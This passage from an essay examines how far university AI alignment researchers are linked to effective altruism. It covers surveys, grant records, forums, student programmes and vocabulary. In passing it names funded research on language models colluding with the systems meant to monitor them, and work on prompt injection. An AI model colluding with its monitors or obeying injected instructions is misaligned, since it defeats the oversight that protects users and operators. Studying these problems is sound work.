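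Three of them already worked on alignment. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a companion analysis, notes that all three were in academia, expected very advanced AI within 50 years, and had some sympathy for the arguments about risk. Three people are too few to generalise from, and at that rate a surveyor would have to interview about 3,200 randomly chosen machine learning researchers to find 100 who worked on alignment. The proportion must be higher now, but randomly sampling the whole discipline is still an inefficient way to find them.

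*Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, including some university researchers, about why they signed. Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recalls how exciting it was in the early days when a system did something unexpected. Anderson was nervous about how the field teaches newcomers. Petersen thought that computer scientists who work hard to gain power over the world don't stop to ask what they want to do with it, and that technical universities might have to require philosophy classes. These are worries about the habits of a profession, and none of them depends on longtermism. But signing the letter doesn't show that the three are alignment researchers.

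*What is the alignment community thinking* is a more recent survey in which 14 named researchers rated their agreement with 14 statements on an 11-point scale. Most of them work on the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and they include the blogger Scott Alexander and the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo, neither of whom is a computer scientist. The "community" in the title therefore overlaps very little with the university laboratories where most academic alignment research takes place.

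### The survey that would answer the question

A useful survey would start from a list compiled independently of the effective altruism (EA) movement. It could cover people who have published alignment papers at the main machine learning conferences, keeping only those with a university affiliation and separating professors from doctoral students. This would miss people who publish only on forums, but few professors do that. Whoever runs the survey should have no money from an EA-linked funder, since a professor who has applied to that funder may not want to criticize effective altruism to a colleague of the people deciding on the grant.

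Surveyors should ask researchers separately whether they call themselves effective altruists, take part in the movement, agree with its ideas, receive its funding, and are described by others as effective altruists. Existing studies do not separate these questions. The answer options for the first question should include "partly", "I used to" and "I don't know what that is". Surveyors should also ask what researchers would have said in 2021, although memories are unreliable.

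Anonymity would matter more than usual in a survey on this question. In the 2023 expert survey that lists Hadfield, 18 respondents did not give permission to publish their names, even though it asked only about safety practices at AI companies. Pollsters sometimes handle questions that people don't like answering with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I consider myself an effective altruist". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, then about 30 per cent of the second group consider themselves effective altruists, and no individual has had to say so directly. But with 100 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 58 per cent. The field is too small for the method to work well,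 so a plain anonymous question would be better.

The surveyors would also need most people to reply. Suppose they invite 200 university researchers, 100 answer, and 30 of those say they are effective altruists. The true share could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply are effective altruists, to 65 per cent, if all of them are. It is hard to guess where in that range it falls, because effective altruists might be keener than others to answer a questionnaire about their movement, or might have more reason to avoid it.

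## What grant records show about money and independence

Professors have the most reason to avoid offending a funder when it pays for most of their laboratory. EA-linked funders paid for a large part of early university alignment research and published many of their grants, so anyone can trace some researchers' funding over a decade. It is much harder to tell whether the money changed what they believed, studied or dared to write.

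### The 2014 conversation and the founding of CHAI

GiveWell was looking into the social implications of AI research when it spoke to Russell. Its *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists the other participants as Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst who later ran Open Philanthropy, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. It contains no remarks attributed to Steinhardt and no explanation of why he was there. He had published his critique of effective altruism the month before, which evidently hadn't kept him out of the conversation.

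Russell thought research on AI risk was stuck because nobody had a technical framework. He proposed a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, who would then need a few years to publish a framework and some results. After that, government funders such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency, might pay for a full programme. He thought earlier funding from either was possible but unlikely. He also expected little help from colleagues, some of whom took talk of danger as an attack on their field. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s gave him the impression that most of them didn't want to think about the long-term effects of AI.

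In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to found CHAI, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell had estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later. The grant would cover 56 to 74 per cent of the first year's budget but about 16 per cent of the later one. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Open Philanthropy's grant was about 72 per cent of the total from all four funders. Its share of the money available for a new centre must have been higher, because Russell had already committed most of the other money.

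Stuart Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because the competition was stiff and the decision was months away. It also forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The forecast did not cover whether anyone at CHAI would be an effective altruist.

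### Grants to university groups and doctoral students

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) covers the renewal of CHAI's founding grant, and another of its pages covers a 2019 supplement for students and postdocs. The dates of two other grants come from *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* and *Princeton University — Graduate Student Support* on Longterm Wiki, a site that copies funders' descriptions. Open Philanthropy recommended every grant in the table except Critch's, which appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

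| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI, founding grant | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt's students, UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 over three years |
| November 2019 | CHAI, students and postdocs | $200,000 over two years |
| January 2021 | CHAI, renewal | $11,955,246 over five years |
| First half of 2021 | Andrew Critch at CHAI | $898,000 |
| April 2022 | Academics at many universities | $16,604,737 |
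| July 2023 | Two doctoral students, Princeton | $500,000 over four years |

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CHAI total $17.7 million. The renewal provided about $2.4 million a year for five years, more than twice the founding grant's annual amount, and would have ended around the start of 2026.

The April 2022 grants came from an open call for projects on deep learning systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names 24 recipients, an average of about $690,000 each if the list is complete. The recipients include Chelsea Finn at Stanford, David Blei at Columbia and Dan Klein at Berkeley, who had established their reputations in machine learning independently of the alignment community.

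Open Philanthropy also paid doctoral students directly. It gave $2.3 million to the 2020 class of its AI Fellowship, and its 2022 fellows included Lauro Langosco, who was studying alignment with Krueger at Cambridge. After the collapse of FTX, it invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost their funding, and gave the University of Maryland $350,000 for Tom Goldstein's work on how neural networks generalise, according to Longterm Wiki.

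Since the funder became Coefficient Giving in 2025, it has continued to support university work. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen announced $1 million for Maksym Andriushchenko's research on the safety of AI agents. Ohio State reported in its *Event Recap* that its faculty's funding from Coefficient Giving totaled over $800,000, for work on subjects such as language models that collude with the systems meant to monitor them.

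These lists are incomplete, and funders revise them. Open Philanthropy first gave the April 2022 total as $14,459,002, and its list then included four people with no university named. Good Ventures' later version omits those four and adds four academics, including Krueger. The Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the movement's own EA Funds and mainly supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, makes grants to anonymous recipients and refers some applicants to private donors who needn't report anything. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists a $41,869 grant to an anonymous Oxford doctoral student for expenses that included meal replacements and a cleaning service. People can want anonymity for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

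The fund also lets grantees check its reports before publication, and Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page on CHAI. A funder that does this is unlikely to publish an unflattering reason for a grant or a grant condition that would embarrass the recipient.

### Krueger's funding, 2021–2025

Krueger's CV lists about $2.33 million from four grants in 2021–2022, all from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The funders' figures appear to differ from his. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,000,000 for his Cambridge group, but he lists $880,000.

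The Long-Term Future Fund explains the difference. It awarded Krueger $200,000 in April 2021 and expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want to support him too. To share the cost, the two funds agreed that the first $120,000 of any money the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund, which leaves $880,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $1 million. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years that same month. Subtracting the $200,000, $880,000 and $250,000 from $2.33 million leaves $1 million, which is presumably his share of the April 2022 grants.

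The total leaves out some grants to his collaborators. Open Philanthropy gave $140,050 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that helps university researchers, to work with him, and £5,000 to Usman Anwar for research with him. Adding both would raise the total to about $2.48 million.

EA-linked funders supplied all the grants Krueger lists for 2021–2022 if the Survival and Flourishing Fund counts as EA-linked, and 62 per cent if it doesn't. Its status is doubtful because most of its money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its two largest grants went to rationalist organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong. But it also gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, another of Krueger's funders, and Oliver Habryka, a regular manager of that fund, was one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six recommenders. The three funders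 therefore didn't assess Krueger entirely independently, although Adam Gleave, not Habryka, wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's case for him.

The grants he lists for 2024–2025 come from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; IVADO, a Montreal research consortium; and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Schmidt Sciences lists him in its programme on trustworthy AI, and CIFAR appointed him to a Canadian AI chair in 2025. The EA-linked share of his newly listed grants fell from 100 per cent to zero.

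His cumulative share changed more slowly. If the newer grants are worth N US dollars, the EA-linked share of everything he lists is 2.33 million divided by (2.33 million + N). New grants worth $1 million would lower that share to 70 per cent, and he would need more than $2.33 million to bring it below half. IVADO and CIFAR are Canadian, so the currency matters. At an exchange rate of 72 US cents, 500,000 Canadian dollars adds only $360,000.

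New awards also don't show which money a researcher is spending. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant would have lasted until about 2025, so Krueger may have been paying people from that EA-linked money while winning new grants elsewhere. Some of the grant may also have stayed in Cambridge when he moved to Montreal.

### Choosing people who already agree

There is strong evidence that funders choose people who already share their worries. Russell's doubts about his field went back to the 1990s, and he described the danger to GiveWell more than two years before CHAI existed. Krueger told the Future of Life Institute that he went into AI because of such risks. Gleave recommended Krueger, citing his work on three earlier research agendas in AI safety.

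Gleave also recommended $250,000 for Amon Elders, who wanted to do a doctorate on AI safety and had co-founded an effective altruism society at the University of Amsterdam. Gleave's main concern was that Elders might end up working on topics that Gleave thought wouldn't affect the long-term future. He hoped this wouldn't happen because Elders was keeping up with safety research. The published description of the grant mentions the society, though it was not necessarily a reason for the grant.

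But Gleave was worried that effective altruism had influenced such a large fraction of the people working on AI safety. He wrote that this meant the field was failing to reach the much larger number of researchers with no connection to the movement. One of his reasons for funding Krueger's laboratory was that it could recruit doctoral students with little previous exposure to safety. An EA fund might therefore have supported a student there because she was not an effective altruist.

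Funders also seem to have selected less for beliefs in open calls than in the large grants to people they already knew. Blei or Klein could apply in 2022 with a good project on making language models truthful, and Open Philanthropy could judge the project without asking about extinction. It may have known more about their opinions than it published, but a grant from that call is poor evidence of what the recipient believes.

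If funders mostly choose people who agree with them, researchers with EA-linked grants will worry more about AI than other researchers do, even if the money never changes anyone's mind. To show influence, a critic has to find a researcher whose work or opinions changed after the grant, or who would have acted differently without it.

### Steering the choice of topics

The Princeton grant is the clearest evidence of a funder steering research. Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen were doctoral students of Elad Hazan who worked on optimisation algorithms, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Longterm Wiki quotes the funder as saying the money would help them "explore transitioning the focus of their graduate work" to AI alignment. Each student's share is $62,500 a year. The funder openly wanted to change what they studied, but the students may already have wanted to switch and applied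 for the money to do so.

Hendrycks makes the broader claim that enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability is misguided and, as Transformer reported, attributed that enthusiasm to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers." Open Philanthropy did fund such work. It listed interpretability as one of the research directions for its April 2022 grants, and David Bau of Northeastern University, one of the recipients, received another $562,128 over two years to interpret large language models.

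The same list also weakens his argument. Only six of its 24 named recipients were working on interpretability, compared with eight on truthful AI and seven on better ways of using human feedback. AI companies also funded interpretability themselves, so Anthropic's researchers didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work. Grant-makers could have made the topic more popular among students without having started the trend, and Hendrycks himself put Anthropic's leaders first.

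He also works on a competing approach, representation engineering, which he describes in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. It looks for higher-level patterns inside a model that represent things like harmfulness, then uses them to control the model. Schmidt Sciences supported this work through a fellowship he received in 2023. He and the interpretability researchers want some of the same students and grants, so he has a personal stake when he judges the grant-makers' taste. He could still be right that the more detailed approach was a poor investment.

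Funders can also influence research by listing the directions they want to support. A professor who sees four directions in a call for proposals will probably describe her project as one of them, and may adjust it to fit. Open Philanthropy has sometimes left the choice to recipients, though. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) describes a "broad mandate" for fellows to work out which research is most valuable, and expresses hope that they will form a community with "like-minded" students and professors. A funder that chooses like-minded people has less need to direct their work.

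Krueger's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund came without restrictions. Gleave considered this the grant's main risk, because Krueger might spend the money on a doctoral student whom the fund wouldn't have chosen. Gleave accepted the risk so that Krueger could make offers quickly, and because Krueger had a strong incentive to recruit good students. The Survival and Flourishing Fund likewise gave Krueger and Critch general support.

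Krueger's stated aim did not change when his funders did. At Cambridge, with EA-linked funding, he worked to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and he is still doing so in Montreal with support from Schmidt Sciences and Canadian institutions. This suggests that he already had that aim when the earlier funders began supporting him, but the evidence isn't decisive, because the newer funders also support safety research.

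Funders could use their existing records to test whether grants change what researchers work on. Long-Term Future Fund managers score applications, so they could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If the two groups had similar interests when they applied, a difference in their topics three years later would be evidence that the grants caused it. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for alignment researchers.

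### Discouraging criticism

The best-known complaint about pressure on critics came from two existential risk researchers who don't work on alignment. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released "Democratising Risk". They argued that the field relied too heavily on contested ideas, including longtermism and total utilitarianism, and that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't make decisions about existential risk for humanity.

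Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the paper. Some people who read drafts had tried to stop them publishing it. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

Their account is good evidence that people in the field were afraid, but it doesn't show that a funder threatened or punished anyone. Some readers may have opposed publication because they thought the paper was bad. The fear had some basis, however, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Kemp's own centre $145,000 that year. Fear can also silence people without any threat. Suppose a doctoral student thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a critical paper will cost her a $200,000 grant. Her expected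 loss is $10,000, and nobody will pay her for the paper. She might sensibly write about something else, even if the funder would have been happy to read the critical paper.

Some researchers have both accepted money from Open Philanthropy and criticised effective altruism. Steinhardt published his critique in 2014 and received $1,111,000 from Open Philanthropy for his Berkeley students in 2019. Hendrycks has criticised effective altruists and grant-makers since his Center for AI Safety received $1,433,000 from Open Philanthropy for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. But by 2024, when he insulted the Bay Area community on the EA Forum, he also had support from Schmidt Sciences, and having several funders may make it easier to criticise one of them.

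Krueger's case is a better test of independence. In 2023, when every grant on his CV was from the three EA-linked funders, he suggested that funders should perhaps pay only for research that outsiders can read and assess. He was criticising both how his funders spent their money and how their other grantees worked. But Gleave had funded him partly to bring alignment research closer to the universities, so at least one funder probably agreed with him.

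As far as is known, none of the three attacked longtermism while depending on EA-linked money. Cremer and Kemp came closer to doing that. Complaints about too little peer review or too much deference are easier for a funder to accept, because it can agree with them and keep funding the same cause. It has less reason to keep funding a cause that rests on a mistake. These examples also come only from people who spoke up. Someone who dropped a critical paper after talking to a worried supervisor would not appear in a grant database or on the EA Forum.

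### The shortage of other funders

In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might soon give CHAI substantial funding. Russell had told GiveWell two years earlier that government money was unlikely until researchers had a framework, and he needed money to develop one. Someone in that position could accept an EA-linked grant without having any view of effective altruism.

But the shortage of funders also made researchers more dependent, since annoying a funder is riskier for a scientist who has no alternative. The shortage explains why accepting the money is weak evidence of a researcher's beliefs, but it is also critics' best reason to worry about her independence.

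The situation has improved since then, though unevenly. Krueger has found other funders, while Coefficient Giving has put over $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, including grants to universities and individual researchers, according to Transformer. Ohio State invited Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences to present their programmes to its faculty at the same event. In *Open call* (2026), sent in March, the University of California, Santa Cruz, told staff about a Coefficient Giving programme and asked applicants to notify its Office of Foundation Relations and submit an intake form. A professor could follow that procedure and win the grant without learning that the funder was connected to effective altruism.

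## Shared forums, training programmes and vocabulary

A professor who has never applied to an EA-linked funder can still post on a rationalist-run website, supervise a student who first heard about AI risk at an EA-funded summer camp, and describe her work in terms that Bostrom or Yudkowsky made popular. Most such ties are weak evidence of membership in EA, though outsiders often treat them as signs of it.

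### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Almost anyone can register on LessWrong to post, comment and vote, and many of its users don't consider themselves effective altruists. Alignment is one of its main subjects, but a Transformer reporter also found posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and a professor may not want her work to appear beside them.

The AI Alignment Forum is much harder to join. The LessWrong team launched it in 2018 to replace an older site, the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page from about 2021, the forum's organisers put the membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. When asked whether working professionally on alignment is enough to join, the organisers answer "Maybe but not definitely!"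 They usually want several existing members to be excited about a person's work first, and they recommend posting on LessWrong to get noticed. Members at that time came from a few organisations and their collaborators, including CHAI, MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the funder Open Philanthropy.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student who worked on interpretability complained about the process after applying three times. The student and a colleague who was already a member had written a review of 70 papers, but the colleague had to post and defend it alone because the forum's software didn't let the student reply to comments. A moderator apologised, blamed a bug for the problem with replies, and explained that members are more like curators than authors. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the forum had said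 they wouldn't take part in an open one. The student answered that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier.

So a researcher who isn't a member may have been keen to join. Membership is better evidence, since it means the people who run LessWrong trust someone's judgement about alignment, but it isn't evidence about how that person thinks one should do good.

The student also didn't want the review to appear only on LessWrong, because academic readers would see it as a site about rationality. The student argued that the AI safety and rationality communities were not the same. The moderator conceded that the association posed some risk to the field's reputation, but thought the forum would have failed without LessWrong's readers. The team built the two sites so that everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. A professor who posts one technical result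 on the forum will turn up in a search of LessWrong, even if she has never read anything else there.

According to the student's complaint, people applying for professorships left longtermist AI safety out of their job talks, except perhaps at Berkeley, because they knew that mentioning it would lose them the offer. This is one student's impression of the job market, but it fits what Krueger and Saphra later told Transformer about academics' suspicion of the field. The complaint also dates from about 18 months before FTX collapsed, so some of the professors' silence must be older than that scandal.

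### From student groups to professors' laboratories

Training programmes connect the forums to the universities. MATS is the best known, and Transformer's reporter describes its funders as a tight circle of EA-aligned donors. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), MATS has been a key point of entry since 2021 for people entering interpretability from outside machine learning. Some of its mentors are professors, and Krueger has a mentor profile on its website.

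The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), a student group at Cambridge, has invited Krueger, who belongs to CHAI, to its members' meetings. CAISH's *Membership Application* mentions past members who went on to MATS and to CHAI. A student could meet Krueger through CAISH, apply to MATS and later join CHAI, dealing with some of the same people throughout. Harvard's student team, AISST, has grown to around 95 members across the college and several graduate schools, including law and business, according to its *Membership Application*. AISST offers members contacts at AI companies and safety organisations, and weekend workshops in the woods.

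These contacts matter even when no funding is involved. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Students who have been through the right groups have this advantage, and a professor who recruits through MATS will meet more of them than one who recruits only through her department. Nobody seems to have published how many MATS participants came through effective altruism groups. The share has probably fallen, since applications have risen steeply.

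### Penn in 2026

At the University of Pennsylvania, effective altruism and AI safety have been closely linked. When Hazem Hassan arrived as a student and looked for the effective altruism club, he found an online workspace with nobody in it. 34th Street Magazine reported that by 2024 all the former organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan revived the club, and at its first general meeting he made the movement's older case for global health, arguing that the cost of training one guide dog for a blind American, about $40,000 in 2013, would have paid for some 2,000 operations in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease. Hassan, the club's president, had planned to become an entrepreneur and give his income away, but the risk from AI has since made him reconsider, and he may end up in alignment.

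Evan Osgood, another Penn student, spent 12 days at the Atlas Fellowship in Berkeley before his last year of high school. A presentation there by alignment researchers convinced him that the problem was serious. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for the programme, which chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants in 2022. Osgood now works with Chris Callison-Burch, a Penn professor, on prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a chatbot will read. Osgood connects Callison-Burch to the fellowship and its two EA-linked funders, though Callison-Burch presumably had no involvement with them. The article doesn't mention Callison-Burch's opinion of effective altruism.

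Brian Berkey, the Penn professor in the article who belongs to the effective altruism movement, teaches business ethics and doesn't work on alignment. He travels cheaply so that he can give more to GiveDirectly, a charity for the world's poor. He thinks the danger from AI is rightly getting more attention, but he doesn't accept the ethical framework behind longtermism.

Groups and camps also put some people off. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, had grants and mentors from the Centre for Effective Altruism, but quit because she disliked "how instrumental" she felt. A former Atlas fellow, given a pseudonym by the magazine, cut down her contact with effective altruists after three men at the camp challenged her feminism. Counting past attendees as sympathisers would include both women.

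### Where the words came from

Bostrom defined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, and people on the forums shortened it to "x-risk". The full phrase has since spread to government reports and newspapers. The abbreviation is still closer to slang, and a researcher who uses it has very likely read something by rationalists or effective altruists, or worked with people who have. Krueger's MATS profile gives "AI x-risk" in brackets after "risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence", which helps applicants who may know only one of the terms.

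"Alignment" has a similar origin, but using the word now indicates much less about a researcher's background. Transformer's reporter traces the modern field to Yudkowsky, who at first wrote about "Friendly AI". The word became common in the mid-2010s, when Russell was also using the term "value alignment". AI companies now use it for the ordinary work of training a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid insults, so a doctoral student can write a thesis on alignment without encountering the older arguments.

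"Human-compatible" is Russell's phrase, used in the name of his centre and the title of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. It indicates a connection with him or his approach. Effective altruists often recommend the book, but someone who uses the phrase is more likely to be referring to a Berkeley research programme than to effective altruism.

### How narrow is "AI safety"?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that researchers use "AI safety", which looks like the most neutral of these terms, more narrowly than they admit. Under the natural definition, which the paper calls the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Under the narrower Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. The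 paper borrows a distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they actually sort cases. It argues that many safety researchers would accept the natural definition if shown it, but in practice treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence comes from how people in the field describe it. In a 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues defined machine learning safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Alignment Forum's organisers said they created it mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also read the phrase "AGI safety", in an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo, as a signal that he accepts the catastrophic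 definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work.) But Ngo may have been naming one branch of a larger field. A document by another researcher, Bowman, supports them better because it uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

They then ask which concept would be best. A good one should explain what the field's central projects have in common and help to reduce harm, and they think the Safety Conception does better on both counts. A researcher testing whether a language model will write hate speech is doing much the same work as one testing whether it will explain how to make a chemical weapon. The choice matters in practice because a field's boundaries influence who reads whom, who gets funding and which experts a government consults. They also reject defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because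 that would exclude theoretical work such as Bostrom's.

A defender of the narrow usage can reply that people who study how to control a system cleverer than its makers need a name for their work, and that they share few methods with someone who audits hiring software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But specialists can have their own conferences without claiming all of "safety", as heart surgeons do without claiming all of medicine. This compromise may be better than either side's position.

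The argument also helps explain why outsiders identify safety researchers with effective altruism. Under the natural definition, someone who audits hiring software is an AI safety researcher, and nobody would assume she was an effective altruist. Under the narrow definition, AI safety concerns a danger that effective altruists are known for worrying about, so outsiders associate the term with them. Ana Reyes, the invented professor, could call her work AI safety in the natural sense, and a journalist could reasonably take her to mean the narrow one.

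### The "Ethics" and "Alignment" stereotypes

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the resulting caricature of two camps, whose names it capitalises to mark them as stereotypes. "Ethics" cares about social harms such as discrimination, thinks recent progress in AI is hype, and rejects effective altruism and longtermism. "Alignment" cares about extinction, believes the hype, treats the problem as technical, and is motivated by effective altruism and longtermism. The quarrel became prominent in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and researchers who study present harms attacked it as a distraction.

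Bristow and her or his co-writers object to nearly every word in this debate.

"Ethics" is misleading because longtermism and effective altruism are themselves positions in moral philosophy. "Long term" is misleading because an uncontrolled system might do serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" only for preventing extinction implies that someone the police wrongly arrest on a computer's advice has no safety problem. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism when a program has unfairly refused someone a job, and it also hides the question of whose wishes a system should be aligned with.

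They think the binary fails mainly because people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, how much companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether anyone should release powerful models openly. Someone's opinion on one doesn't determine their opinion on the others. People in both camps also tend to distrust technology companies and want regulation. When opinions on separate questions line up into two camps, which political scientists call sorting, each side can caricature the other more easily. Krueger is a counterexample, since his MATS profile lists AI ethics and algorithmic manipulation alongside extinction.

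But Bristow and colleagues seem not to notice how much of the stereotype they keep. In describing how the camps really differ, they write that Alignment's research agenda expresses mainly utilitarian values, and that the field in its present form consists largely of members of one epistemic community. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks, who attacks utilitarianism, or with Russell, whose argument works for anyone who objects to gambling with other people's lives. An agenda can suit utilitarians even if the researchers who set it aren't utilitarians. For the second claim, Bristow and colleagues rely on the First Monday paper, which didn't count professors.

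### Two communities and the word "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic interpretability" began as a technical term, became a label for a community, and then stopped indicating who belonged to it. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 for work on image-recognition models. Researchers usually interpreted such models by highlighting the pixels that most affected the answer, and Olah wanted a name for work that tried to figure out the computation inside. In 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had been publishing analyses of the insides of language models since about 2016, and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018.

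Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings.

| Meaning | What it covers | Does it place the researcher in a community? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Causal explanations of how a model's internal steps turn input into output | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community | Yes |
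| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI models, especially language models | No |

The induction head is a standard example of the narrow technical meaning. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because one of its components finds an earlier "A" and attends to whatever followed it. Researchers can check this by interfering with the component and seeing whether the prediction changes. NLP researchers had also done such causal experiments, so the method can't be what separated the groups.

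Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, or even in machine learning, and had come because they thought language models posed an existential risk that understanding the models better might reduce. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community opposed publishing at all, in case it helped others build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the newcomers existed.

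Neel Nanda's guide to the field shows that by 2022 the technical definition of "mechanistic" had little effect on which work was given the label. He counted activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, later suspected that the distinction mainly concerned "the authors' social network".

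The newer community attracted the students and much of the money. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech professor, on researchers' excitement about the subject before they start a doctorate, and write that effective altruist charities have given millions in grants for it. Many NLP researchers then adopted the word to show that they were part of the conversation, so it no longer separated the communities.

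Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side and are not neutral, though they credit the newcomers with the whole field's popularity. They assign people to a community by how a paper's lead authors entered the field, so their finding that the communities differ in background partly follows from their method. The method can also produce odd results. One of their examples of the newcomers' ignorance of earlier work is a complaint by Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, about a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others. Hendrycks is a critic of both mechanistic interpretability and effective altruism, but Belinkov evidently saw him as much like the other newcomers.

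### How much a shared word or venue proves

A sign of membership in effective altruism is informative only to the extent that members show it more often than non-members. In a hypothetical group of 100 alignment researchers, 20 are effective altruists. If 90 per cent of the effective altruists and 30 per cent of the others write "x-risk", then 18 effective altruists and 24 others use the term, and someone who uses it has a 43 per cent chance of being an effective altruist. That is higher than 20 per cent but still less than half. If 95 per cent of the effective altruists and 85 per cent of the others write "alignment", using that word raises the chance only to 22 per cent.

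Several signs that a researcher is an effective altruist may be little better evidence than one, because they can share a cause. Suppose a professor writes "x-risk", posts on the Alignment Forum and mentors for MATS, and that each of these is three times as common among effective altruists as among others. If the signs were independent, they would raise the chance that she is an effective altruist from about 20 per cent to 87 per cent. But she could do all three because she works on the danger of extinction from AI. People who do that work use the word because their colleagues do, post where the readers are, and mentor where the applicants are. Among them, the signs might be hardly more common in effective altruists than in anyone else, so the second and third would add almost nothing to the first.

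Knowing when someone began using a term or forum helps a little in judging their social ties. Someone who was writing about "x-risk" in 2010, or posting on the Agent Foundations Forum in 2015, belonged to a small circle and probably knew many of the people in it, while someone who picked up the word in 2025 may have learned it from a newspaper.

It is equally unsafe to infer that a speaker who uses no insider vocabulary is not an effective altruist. The job candidates of 2021 had learned to leave longtermist AI safety out of their talks, so a committed effective altruist who wanted the job could have given a lecture without any of those terms.

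## When critics and officials apply the label

Even if researchers avoid the label in a job talk, other people can still apply it to them. Academic critics, mostly on the left, have tied AI safety research to effective altruism since 2022. They think that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful. In September 2026 the Trump administration and its allies began making the same connection, but because they think such talk holds the companies back.

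### Gebru, Torres and "TESCREAL"

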